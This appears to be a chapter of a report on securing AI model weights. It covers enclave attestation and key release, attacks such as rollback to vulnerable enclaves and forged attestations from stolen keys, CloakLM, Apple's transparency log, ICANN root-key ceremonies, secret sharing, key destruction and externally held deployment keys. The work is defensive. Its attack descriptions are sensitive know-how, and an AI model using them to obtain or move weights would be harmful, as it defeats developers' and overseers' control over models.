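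6. The enclave recovers the file's key, decrypts the weights, loads them onto the AI chips and starts answering requests.

Messages between the enclave and the key service pass through the host, the part of the server outside the enclave. The design assumes that an attacker may control the host. The host can copy the key service's reply but can't decrypt it, because the private key from the new pair never leaves the enclave. If the host substitutes its own public key, the signature no longer matches. Resending an old attestation doesn't help the attacker either, because only the enclave that produced it could read the reply.

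Suppose an engineer adds one line to the enclave's software that saves its memory to a file for debugging. The software's hash changes, so the server starts but never receives the key. To get the key, she would have to get the new hash onto the approved list. Access to the weights therefore depends more on who can change that list than on who can log in to the server.

Anthropic wants to keep the trusted software small, so in its version most of the server's software runs outside the protected area, where it handles only encrypted data and engineers can change it often. A small program called the loader decrypts the weights, passes them to the AI chips and returns encrypted answers. The loader accepts programs for the AI chips only if a company server has signed them, which is meant to guarantee that several engineers have reviewed the code. An auditor should examine this signing server as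 closely as the approved list, because someone who controlled it could run new code on the weights without changing the loader's hash.

The loader could also enforce other rules. Anthropic suggests an additional egress limit or a requirement that a safety classifier sign off before the model runs. The classifier requirement might have prevented the eleven-month gap on Anthropic's feedback platforms, because a flag set elsewhere could not override a loader that required the classifier's signature.

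### Whom the enclave keeps out

*Trust & Threat Model*, published by the chip maker NVIDIA, lists what the company's confidential virtual machines protect against. (A virtual machine is a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others.) According to the list, a host administrator should be unable to read the protected memory, an attacker who copies the disk should find only encrypted weights, and standard debugging tools should not work on the protected software.

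Confidential inference would have helped Anthropic answer its critics. With a working enclave, even a data-centre manager with full privileges or a hacker who took over the host would get only an encrypted file and a machine whose memory they couldn't read.

NVIDIA divides the responsibilities among several parties so that none of them needs complete control:

| Party | What the others trust it to do | What it should not get |
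|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Define the approved software and the rules for releasing keys | Access to the customer's infrastructure and stored data |
| Customer | Decide which data enters the service and what to log | Unencrypted weights or their keys |
| Platform operator | Start the machines correctly and keep them running | Unencrypted weights, their keys or decrypted memory |
| Key-release authority | Apply the rules and keep records | Control of the host machines, by default |

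The platform operator can still turn off the machines or block the network, so a cloud company can stop a model from running even if it cannot copy it. It might have to do this under an order like the one against Claude Fable 5.

NVIDIA says its system does not protect against a malicious software image from the model provider, flaws in the code that runs the model, or an application that logs what users type. The system also does not protect against side channels, physical attacks, or a compromised administrator of the key-release system.

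Confidential inference doesn't control who may ask the model questions, either. The contractors who reached Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor would have received the same answers if the model had run in an enclave.

### Approving the wrong software

The key service only compares hashes, which doesn't verify that the software behind an approved hash is safe or does what it claims. Somebody has to verify that before adding the hash to the list.

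Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to read the enclave's source code. The model owner can then check that the program does not leak the weights, and the cloud company can check that it does not leak customers' data. The code can be shared because it contains no secrets. The program is a general-purpose loader that can serve many models.

Even if the source code is safe, whoever compiles it could add something to the version that computers run, and so could an intruder in the system that compiles it. The best defence is a reproducible build, which always turns the same source code into exactly the same file. Each party compiles the program separately, and they compare hashes of the results. If the hashes match, anything added during compilation would have to come from something they all share, such as a corrupted compiler. Using as little outside code as possible also means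 fewer things can go wrong.

Software that was safe to approve can become unsafe later. Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in version 1 of the loader, and the developer moves its servers to version 2 but leaves version 1's hash on the approved list. An attacker who controls a server can start version 1, which produces a genuine attestation, and then exploit the flaw once the key arrives. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. Because the old hash lets an attacker undo the upgrade, the developer has to remove it as soon as its servers have moved. Anti-rollback mechanisms, which stop a system from returning to an older state, can help keep it off the list.

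Removing a hash only stops future key releases. If an attacker already has the key, the developer has to encrypt the weights again with a new one, but the old key still opens any encrypted copies stolen earlier. An attacker can also steal an encrypted file now and wait years for a leaked key or a better way to break the encryption, so developers should guard the encrypted file too, even though the design allows them to store it less securely.

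### Who can change the key service's rules

Anyone who can edit the rules of the key service can add a rule that gives them the key. The list of people with decryption access therefore includes everyone who can change that list, even if they have never asked for the weights. The location of the key service affects who those people are. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it:

| Location | Advantage | Remaining weakness |
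|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service | Easy to set up; may already support enclave checks | The cloud company, or an intruder in the developer's account, could change the rules |
| A machine the developer controls | An intruder in the cloud account cannot edit the rules | The developer must secure the machine and its connection, and check attestations correctly |
| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves the protected hardware | Hard to build, especially if the enclave has no permanent storage |

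The paper reads RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring the key service to be inside the enclave. RAND also asks for protection against physical attacks at those levels, and for enclave software that has been specified, audited and signed in advance.

Some enclaves can keep the decryption key only in memory, so they have to stay on permanently. If every enclave holding the key lost power, the key would be lost and the encrypted weights would be permanently unusable. A developer would probably want a backup of the key or an unencrypted copy of the weights, but either one would be another way to get the weights without going through the enclave. An auditor should ask what happens after a total power failure, because the answer will probably reveal where the backup is.

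A developer can also keep the key service offline and connect it only when a server needs to load the weights. This suits a dangerous model that runs rarely, but it would be inconvenient for a busy public service whose servers restart often. In either case, the key service should record every key it releases. An auditor can then compare that record with the number of servers that legitimately started and investigate any extra releases.

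A different company can also check the attestations. Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that customers of Google's Confidential Space could have Intel verify the environment before the key service releases any keys. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from the AI developer Cohere describes a Cohere product that uses the same Intel service. Customers then don't have to rely on the cloud company's own check. But Intel also makes some of the processors involved, so it isn't independent of the hardware. And if the customer writes the rules for releasing keys, a dishonest administrator working for the customer can still change them.

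Anthropic was also exploring systems in which other organisations check the trusted code and run their own key services. This could prevent the developer from approving new software alone, if the outside organisation's key is required and the developer has no copy of it.

### Gaps in the hardware

Confidential computing started with CPUs, but large models run mainly on separate AI chips. The H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, according to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025). The CPU still handles the weights before sending them to the H100, so it needs its own enclave. Otherwise an attacker could steal the weights before they reach the GPU.

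When Anthropic published its design, some of its AI chips did not fully support confidential computing. Anthropic planned to rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines from each other. This interim design would make theft harder for many of the providers' employees, but it would still require trusting those who control the hypervisor or have physical access to the machines.

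The hardware has improved since then. In June 2026 Google offered confidential computing with several NVIDIA chips, including a preview with the newer Blackwell generation. Protecting a model across many machines is harder. According to *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), NVIDIA's protection extends to a single rack at most and does not cover the network between racks. If a model is spread across several machines, one machine without the necessary support can break the protection.

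In autumn 2025, researchers also published three attacks that defeated enclaves already on the market, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The first two affected servers with an older type of memory, while TEE.fail also worked on the newer type and against the latest protections from Intel and AMD. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers had extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that still had trusted status.

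Stealing an attestation key can do more damage than reading one server's memory. The thief can sign false measurements and make unprotected software look like an approved enclave. A key service that accepts the signature would then send the decryption key to the thief. TEE.fail showed that AI software can run without the protections and still pass NVIDIA's checks, because NVIDIA's system relies on the processor's enclave.

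SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD published advisories, but according to SC Media, neither company plans to fix the problem. This is consistent with chip makers' usual practice of excluding physical attacks from their threat models.

All three attacks require physical access, and TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). These requirements are a much bigger obstacle for a hacker in another country than for the cloud company's own staff, some of whom work next to the machines while others administer the operating system. The attack needs only cheap equipment and about three minutes, so the developer still depends on locked racks, cameras and the presence of a second person.

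### CloakLM: scrambling the memory

An attacker who gets past the access controls on an AI chip may find the weights unencrypted. Jain and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's confidential mode restricts who can read the chip's main memory but does not encrypt its contents, because decrypting the weights for every calculation would be too slow. Their program, CloakLM, makes a stolen copy of that memory harder to use.

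Software normally stores a model's weights in long, orderly stretches of memory, so a thief can work out where each layer begins and ends. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their contents across the chip in 2-megabyte blocks. The serving software keeps a map of the blocks, so the model works as before. CloakLM also fills the connection between the processor and the AI chip with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone copying data through it.

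The researchers tested CloakLM against an attacker who had copied the chip's memory, knew the model's design and had a correct answer to check against. Without CloakLM, the attacker reassembled up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, reassembling even 64 megabytes took longer than that, because the attacker was trying block orders one after another, and the 32 blocks in a piece of that size can be arranged in about 10<sup>35</sup> orders.

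An attacker might not have to try every order if, for example, the contents of two blocks showed that they belonged together. The paper acknowledges that determined attackers may eventually get around the defence. Another of its tests, against eavesdropping on the connection, simulated the attack in software and used a small classification model, so that result is weaker evidence about frontier models.

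The measured cost was low:

| Part of the system | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Answering requests | No measurable slowdown |
| Loading the model | 9.1 seconds extra for 8 billion weights; 35.5 seconds for 30 billion |
| Scrambling the memory | About 1.5 seconds for each AI chip |

The paper gives the loading delay as about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, but its examples fit better with 1.1 seconds per billion weights, or just over half a second per gigabyte at two bytes per weight. Either delay is small for a server that runs for days between restarts. Constant scrambling would slow the model down, but the researchers found little effect when they scrambled only once every 1,000 to 1,500 processing steps. They cite earlier studies that found a slowdown of roughly 10 to 20% from confidential computing itself.

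CloakLM assumes that the host is honest, whereas an enclave is supposed to work even when the host is hostile, so CloakLM can't replace an enclave. An attacker who controls the host can read the map and put the blocks back in order. CloakLM would not stop someone with a stolen attestation key either, because that person could get the decryption key and would not need to reassemble anything. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft more expensive, and recommend using CloakLM alongside confidential computing.

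### Apple's public log

Anthropic's design lets a key service check the software but gives the public no way to see what the service has approved. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, offers something close to that public view. It runs AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, and it protects the user's data but was not designed to keep the model's weights secret.

Apple enters the measurements of every software release in a transparency log, a public record that it can add to but can't alter without detection. When a user sends a request, their device asks the servers for attestations and encrypts the request only for servers whose software matches an entry in the log, according to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*. A server running secret software would therefore receive no readable requests, and if Apple logged the software first, outsiders could see that it existed.

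Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check that the log is consistent, download the software and run it on their own Macs. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaces it. Software may therefore process people's data for up to three months before any outsider can examine it, although Apple can't later deny having used it.

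Even software that outsiders can inspect may be unsafe. In July 2026 the security company Sentry announced that its founder, Drinor Selmanaj, had received $150,000 from Apple for finding a flaw in Private Cloud Compute (*Beyond Prompt Injection*, 2026). The flaw was in a check that runs when a server starts. Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple Private* (2026) reports that Selmanaj could write files with the highest privileges and send data connected with AI requests to his own machine. The log did not prevent the flaw, but publishing the software and paying for reports of flaws gave an outsider the opportunity and a reason to look for one.

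Apple also plans for physical attacks. It photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the server, and checks them again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) covers the controls on the system that sets up the servers from May 2025 to April 2026, and Ernst & Young has examined those controls. In case someone breaks into a server anyway, Apple lets only a few servers read each request and makes it hard to steer a particular person's requests to the compromised one.

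In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA chips and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company supplements confidential computing with an unalterable record of all the hardware. The most sensitive components also need attestations that rest on at least two independent manufacturers, so a thief with only one manufacturer's attestation key should fail the check. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

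Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute. It also has a public record of its server software, and users' devices can check that software before sending data, according to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026). Two large companies have adopted public logs, so they are practical at scale.

### What carries over to weights

The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that a system like Apple's can protect weights as well as data. If the weights are readable only inside the protected area, a thief has to break the same defences that guard users' requests. The developer could also log all software that is allowed to receive the weights' key, and build a key service that refuses to send the key to any software missing from the log. Auditors could then examine a complete list of approved software, including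 any old versions that the developer should have removed.

Some of the protection does not carry over to weights. Apple's log works because a check on the user's own device determines whether data is sent. (Apple also writes the device's software, so it could weaken the check in an update, but researchers would have a chance to notice.) A key service for weights normally belongs to the developer, who could change it to allow unlogged software, and no user's device would prevent this.

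A successful break-in also exposes more when the target is model weights rather than user data. An attacker who takes over one of Apple's servers can read only a small fraction of users' requests. But every group of servers that runs a model holds all its weights, so an attacker who breaks into one group can steal them all. Spreading the work across many groups limits how much user data one break-in exposes, but it gives an attacker more places to try to steal the weights.

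The largest difference is that a user's request is encrypted before it leaves the user's device, while weights usually start out unencrypted on the developer's training machines, where they may stay for months before anyone puts them in an enclave. Attestation shows what software a particular server has loaded, but it does not cover copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that insecure backups can defeat these protections.

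The paper suggests two ways to deal with these earlier copies. The developer can secure the training machines as well as possible and destroy the unencrypted weights once the encrypted version is ready. This is easier, but outsiders would have to trust that the developer had found every copy. Alternatively, the developer can train the model inside an enclave from the start, so that even its own staff never have direct access to the weights. Auditors could then trace the weights through a series of attested machines and recorded key releases. They would still have to trust the hardware and the approved software, but would no longer have to search every disk the developer had ever used. The paper does not design such a training system, leaving that to future work by others.

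## Splitting and destroying keys: the internet's root key and Apple's key vaults

Even with a secure enclave, someone has to look after the decryption key. An administrator who holds it alone can take the weights, and if the key is lost in an accident and nobody can replace it, the developer may lose the weights too. ICANN and Apple have handled versions of this problem for years. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, requires several people to meet before anyone can use the internet's root signing key. Apple destroyed the cards that would have let its staff change the vaults protecting its customers' passwords.

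### The root key ceremony

When someone types a web address, their computer looks it up in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. An attacker who forges the answer can send that person to a false site. A security extension called DNSSEC lets computers check digital signatures on the answers, and those signatures form a chain starting from a single root key. Whoever controlled that key could sign false entries at the top of the address book.

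IANA, the part of ICANN that keeps the internet's central registries, manages the root key. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* explains that people usually meet four times a year to use it. In a typical ceremony, the root key signs a set of working keys, which the company Verisign then uses for three months to sign the address book.

The root key is stored in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it. IANA keeps them at two guarded sites, in California and Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS November 2020* (2020) sets out who has to be there:

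1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together.
2. Two safe controllers, one from each of two pairs, give access to the HSMs and to a set of deposit boxes.
3. At least three of the seven crypto officers open their boxes with keys they have brought from home. Each box contains a smartcard in a sealed bag.
4. The officers put their cards into the HSM one at a time, which activates it.
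5. The participants compare the hash of Verisign's request with the expected one, and the HSM signs.

This takes at least seven people in four roles. The officers come from organisations with no connection to ICANN or Verisign. Every smartcard has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), so the protection comes from the cards, the boxes and the people rather than the PIN.

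If all the HSMs failed, IANA could load an encrypted backup of the root key onto a new one. It has split the backup's decryption key among seven other outsiders, any five of whom can rebuild it. They keep their shares in sealed bags in different parts of the world and must prove each year that they still have them. IANA probably requires five people for recovery, rather than the three needed for an ordinary ceremony, because recovery creates another working copy of the root key, while a ceremony only uses an existing one and returns it to the safe.

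IANA streams its ceremonies and publishes the recordings. The page for *Root KSK Ceremony 58* (2025), for example, has the broadcast and separate audit footage. A viewer can check that the participants followed the script, and anyone can check the resulting signatures with the public key. The footage can't show whether anyone opened the safe on another day, so outsiders depend on entry logs, numbered bags and an external auditor for that.

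### Splitting a secret with a straight line

If a key is cut into pieces and shared among several people, each piece reveals part of the key, and losing any piece makes the whole key unusable. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979, based on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

Take a tiny example in which any two of three people should be able to recover the secret number 7. The numbers wrap around at 11, like hours on an 11-hour clock, so 11 becomes 0 and 15 becomes 4. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, in this case 4, which gives the line 7 + 4*x*. Each person receives one point on it:

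- Person 1: 7 + 4 = 11, which becomes 0
- Person 2: 7 + 8 = 15, which becomes 4
- Person 3: 7 + 12 = 19, which becomes 8

Together, persons 1 and 2 see the line rise from 0 to 4 in one step, so the slope is 4. Going back one step from person 1 gives 0 − 4 = −4, which is 7 on this clock. Persons 2 and 3 find the same slope, and going back two steps from person 2 gives 4 − 8 = −4, or 7 again. Persons 1 and 3 see a rise of 8 over two steps, which is also a slope of 4.

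Person 2, acting alone, knows only that the line has the value 4 at step 2. If the secret were 0, a slope of 2 would fit. If it were 1, a slope of 7 would fit, because 1 + 14 = 15, which becomes 4. Each of the 11 possible secrets has exactly one slope that fits, and the slope was random, so person 2 has learned nothing about the secret, and a faster computer wouldn't help.

Real systems do the same with very large numbers, and use curves instead of lines when the quorum is larger than two. In a 5-of-7 split, any five of the seven points determine the curve.

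A split key is vulnerable when its shares are created and when they are recombined, because the machine doing either holds the whole secret and could keep a copy. IANA therefore generates its backup key inside an HSM and exports it only as shares. Replacing a holder doesn't cancel their old share, so an organisation that replaces several holders should also change the key.

### How many people to require

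A quorum can fail because enough holders are corrupt to misuse the key, or because too many have lost their shares for anyone to use it. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of losing their share, all independently. If there are two holders and both shares are needed, the chance of misuse is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. The chance of a lockout is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%, since losing either share is enough.

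| Quorum | Chance of misuse | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 19% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 3-of-7 (using the root key) | 0.38% | 0.02% |
| 5-of-7 (recovering the root key) | 0.0006% | 2.6% |

A 3-of-5 quorum protects better than 2-of-2 against both collusion and lockout, though it means finding three more people to trust. IANA's quorum for using the root key puts more weight on avoiding lockout, because IANA needs the key every three months. Its quorum for the recovery shares puts more weight on preventing collusion, since IANA hopes never to need them.

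IANA also assumes that 5% of its trusted people are dishonest, and estimates the chance of a successful conspiracy at less than one in a million. The chance of finding three dishonest officers is 0.38%, or about 1 in 270. A conspiracy also needs a dishonest safe controller from each pair, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 28,000. Finally, it needs a dishonest administrator and a dishonest witness, which lowers the chance below one in a million as long as no more than three people can fill each of those roles.

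### When the holders fail together

These figures assume that the holders fail independently. If there is also a 1% chance that a single event, such as an order from a shared employer, corrupts everyone at once, the chance of misuse rises to 1.2% for 2-of-2 and 1.1% for 3-of-5. Most of the risk now comes from the shared event, so adding holders makes little difference. If three of the five holders do what the same manager tells them, and that manager has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance of misuse is at least 5%, more than forty times the figure in the table.

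Lockouts can also have shared causes, and the root key had two within three months in 2020. *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (Schneier, 2020) reports that on 11 February, the day before a ceremony in California, staff couldn't open one of the two safes because part of the lock wouldn't retract. Some participants had already flown in, but the safe would have stayed shut however many officers had brought their keys.

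IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said that the ceremony could move to the replica site in Virginia, but this wasn't necessary. Workers started working on the safe on Friday morning and had opened it by Saturday. Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, set the new start for midnight UTC that night, about three days late. IANA reported no interruption to DNSSEC. The delay was harmless because IANA's procedures leave Verisign with at least 33 days of signatures in hand at the time of a ceremony.

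Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) record that three of the seven officers for the Virginia site lived in the United States, just enough for a ceremony, but only two of them could come on the planned day in April. Without a ceremony, DNSSEC checks would have started to fail in July. The 0.02% in the table does not apply to an event that keeps officers in several countries at home.

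ICANN moved the ceremony to California and held it without the officers there in person. Four officers gave their deposit-box keys to staff, who stood in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). ICANN planned to have seven people in the building while the officers took part online. It also planned to produce nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains the arrangements.

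### A split key and an editable rule

The April ceremony was a sensible response to an emergency, but it showed that the officers restrain ICANN less than the 3-of-7 rule suggests. The smartcards are in boxes inside IANA's own safes, and the officers hold only the keys to the boxes. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill the boxes open on camera if the officers can't attend and the signatures are about to expire. According to the ICANN minutes, the sites were "expressly designed to allow for staff-only ceremonies" after a disaster.

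An internal ICANN committee changed the rules on 6 April 2020 to allow the special arrangements. It did not have to consult the public, although ICANN did consult the officers and others. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), such changes still take effect as soon as the committee publishes them. This power to change the rules is a reset path. It is well documented, and IANA would find it hard to use unnoticed, but an auditor who checked only the three-of-seven requirement would miss it.

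The recovery shares are much harder to get around. Their holders keep them at home, so drilling in California won't recover them, and a committee vote can't replace a missing share. If fewer than five holders cooperate, ICANN can't decrypt the backup. It could create a new root key instead, but DNS server operators around the world would have to accept the new key before their machines trusted it.

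Company approval systems are usually closer to the first arrangement, since an administrator who can edit the rules can lower the number of required approvals from two to one. A properly split 3-of-5 key has no such rule to edit, because any two shares contain no information about the key.

One drawback of splitting a key is that a quorum that rebuilds it can use it for any purpose, whereas approval software can tie each approval to a particular file, reason and deadline. This matters more for weights than for the root key. Each root key signature is valid for at most 21 days, which limits the damage a tricked quorum can do with it, but decrypting a model's weights once may release them permanently. A developer should therefore combine key splitting with approval software, and rebuild the key only inside an HSM or an enclave that checks where the weights are going.

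### Apple's key vaults

Apple's iCloud Keychain stores people's passwords. Someone who loses all their devices needs a way to get the passwords back, but Apple doesn't want its own staff, or anyone who breaks into its servers, to be able to get them too. Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* describes groups of hardware security modules (HSMs) that guard a recovery record for each user.

To recover the passwords, the user signs in, answers a text message and enters a security code. The HSMs check the code without sending it to Apple. Each HSM in the group also independently checks that the user hasn't made too many attempts. The group releases the record only if a majority agrees, so tampering with one HSM's count isn't enough to get past the limit.

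After several wrong codes, the record locks and the user has to call Apple Support for more attempts. The HSMs destroy the record after the tenth failure, so Support can't keep granting attempts. Ten random guesses at a six-digit code have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it. Without a limit, a computer could quickly try all one million codes.

That limit exists only in the HSMs' built-in software (firmware). Someone who could install different firmware could remove the limit, and a government might order Apple to do so. Apple says it has destroyed the administrative cards that allowed firmware changes. Any attempt to alter the firmware or read the group's private key makes the HSMs delete that key, leaving every record they protect unreadable. Apple then tells the affected users, who can enrol again.

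Apple can use such a drastic rule because the records are backups. Most users still have a working phone with their passwords on it, and only those who have lost every device lose anything permanently. A developer that sealed the only copy of its model this way would lose the model if a fault triggered the erasure.

Destroying the cards also protects only the records already in the vault, since Apple could in principle update its users' devices to send future records to a different vault with weaker rules. Outsiders mostly have to trust that Apple destroyed every card. They can check ICANN's ceremonies more easily, although ICANN has kept more ways to get around its own rules.

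### Counters and fuses

Apple's limit of ten attempts would be useless if an attacker could save a copy of the vault's state, guess nine times, restore the copy and start again. The count of attempts therefore has to be stored where an attacker can't reset it to an earlier value.

Chips can do this with a fuse or a one-way counter. A fuse is a tiny component that the chip can change once, usually with a burst of current, and no later command can restore it. A one-way counter has an instruction to add one but none to subtract. Some chips build their counters from fuses, so a counter made of 32 fuses can go up only 32 times.

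Anti-rollback uses such a counter to keep an attacker from restarting an old, flawed version of the program that loads the weights. When the developer installs version 2, the chip's counter goes up to 2, and the chip will no longer start any lower version.

This works under some conditions:

- The code that checks the counter must itself be impossible to replace, so manufacturers usually put it in permanent memory on the chip.
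- The counter must be in protected hardware. If it is an ordinary file, restoring an old backup also restores the old count.
- Every machine has to make the move. A spare server in a storeroom whose counter still says 1 will happily run version 1.
- The people who sign new versions must be trustworthy. They can take the flawed program, number it 3 and sign it, and every chip will accept it.

The last condition is needed because a counter prevents a return to old software but doesn't block new software that does the same thing. Blown fuses also can't be reset, so if version 2 turns out to be broken, the developer can't go back to version 1 while it works on a repair.

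### Erasing a file by destroying its key

Wiping a file of several terabytes from hundreds of disks is slow and hard to check. If the file is encrypted, destroying its 32-byte key should instantly have the same effect. IANA does something similar with old root keys. A replaced key expires 30 days after it goes into retention, and staff destroy it at the next ceremony at each site without archiving a copy. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) lists destroying two hardware security modules (HSMs) among the objectives of the August ceremony.

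If a key exists only as shares, it can be destroyed without collecting all of them. A 5-of-7 key, which takes five of seven shares to rebuild, is lost once three shares are destroyed, because only four remain. Any three holders could therefore permanently destroy the key without asking the others, which might suit a developer that wants outsiders to be able to retire a dangerous model. Three careless holders could also destroy it by accident. A 3-of-7 key survives until five shares are gone.

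Destroying the key erases the weights only if all of the following are true:

1. No unencrypted copy of the weights survives in a backup, an old checkpoint or the memory of a running server.
2. No spare key survives, including one in a backup HSM or one stored in encrypted form under another key.
3. Nobody can create the key again, for example from a password or a stored starting value.
4. The encryption stays unbroken for as long as anyone has the encrypted file.

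Filming the destruction of an HSM doesn't prove that no other HSM holds the same key. The best evidence is a complete record of every copy from the key's creation. IANA creates root keys at planned ceremonies and sends copies between sites in sealed, labelled bags. If it loses track of even one copy in transit, it must treat the key as compromised and must never put it into use. A developer that followed this rule from the first day of training would know which copies to destroy. If a developer had instead trained for months on unencrypted weights, filming the destruction of every key it owned would prove very little, because unencrypted copies of the weights could still exist.

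### The December 2026 disclosures

The fourth condition had received little attention in discussions of model weights. But on 2 December 2026, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some current cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers.

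On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so patching one program won't remove them. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to those standards, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

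Almost everything else is secret. The companies have not said which methods are weaker than people thought, by how much, what equipment an attack would need, or exactly when they made the discoveries. In its guidance, the NSA tells government operators to remove several common methods, including some that protect websites. It doesn't say that anyone has broken them, and it had never approved them for those operators' systems. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and that "it's a big deal", according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

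The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their research on cryptography. The NSA did not immediately respond to an inquiry from the news agency AFP (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). The companies argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things.

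A few days before the government's announcement, Anthropic had published a different result, about the lattice mathematics behind some of the new standards. The two companies say it is unrelated to the secret weaknesses. Anthropic described the result as theoretical, with no practical consequences today, but said it lowered the company's long-term confidence in one kind of lattice. Developers should still move to the new standards, but it would be unwise to build a system whose encryption can't be changed again.

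The disclosures matter for stored weights because a thief who has copied an encrypted file can wait for its encryption to fail. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Destroying the key, even in front of witnesses, doesn't protect a stolen copy if its encryption later fails. A ten-year-old model would probably have lost most of its commercial value, but it might still help someone build a weapon.

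The weakest part may be the way the key to the weights file is sent, rather than the encryption on the file itself. Systems normally encrypt large files with a cipher that uses the same key to lock and unlock, and often use public-key methods to protect that key when sending it to the server that will run the model. The new standards replace public-key methods, so the secret weaknesses are probably there. An attacker who records the message containing the key and copies the encrypted file can unlock the weights if the public-key method fails, without breaking the file's cipher. Developers can reduce this risk now by sending keys with post-quantum methods and by deleting old encrypted copies along with their keys. Secret sharing doesn't have this weakness, because a single share of a key is useless no matter how good the attacker's mathematics is.

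The root key could also be compromised if its cryptography failed. Anyone who calculated the private key from the public one could forge signatures without involving any of the officers. The key uses 2048-bit RSA, a public-key method, while the NSA suggests 3072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet upgrade. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) would replace RSA with an elliptic-curve method, but a large quantum computer could break either one.

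If the root key were compromised, IANA plans to create a new one, choosing its method and length afresh, and aims to be able to publish a temporary key within 48 hours. The rest of the internet would then have to switch quickly. An orderly replacement takes much longer: *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, by Wessels and Arends, describes one that took several years and was due to finish in October 2026. Once DNS servers stop trusting the old key, signatures forged with it no longer work, but a developer has no comparable way to disable a stolen copy of its weights.

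## Deployment keys held by an outside body: model locking

A developer that splits its decryption key among its own staff can still release a model whenever those staff agree. Under model locking, the developer could deploy a finished model only with a key or signature from an outside body. AI chips would encrypt the weights they output, while training and testing would continue as usual.

*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes the necessary hardware, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a simpler chip, the secure processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the secure processor, which could block the data, encrypt it, or sign statements about what the AI chip had computed.

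One use they suggest is to keep weights on a cluster until another party has signed a confirmation. In their example, the signature only confirms that a regulator has received certain test results. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) go further in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a plan for pausing AI training worldwide. In their version, called model locking, the outside body assesses the model and may refuse to release it. This veto gives the outside body far more power than confirming receipt of test results would, and most objections to model locking are about the veto.

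### From training to deployment

The two proposals leave some details open, but a locked model could reach a new data centre like this:

1. The developer trains the model on locked chips. The weights are readable only inside the sealed enclosures, and the secure processors encrypt whatever passes between chips.
2. Staff test the model on the same cluster. They can question it but can't save a readable copy.
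3. Backups leave the cluster in encrypted form, and only approved chips can decrypt them.
4. The outside body studies the test results, or runs its own tests.
5. If it approves, it signs a message containing the model's hash, the list of chips that may run the model, and any conditions.
6. The secure processors check the signature and encrypt the weights for the new data centre's chips, which check the approval again before running the model.

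The outside body can test the model without having the weights. Petrie and colleagues describe a private evaluation in which the developer supplies encrypted weights and the tester supplies an encrypted test. A secure processor runs the test and releases only the result, such as pass or fail. Because neither side sees what the other supplied, the developer can't train the model to pass the test and the tester can't steal the model.

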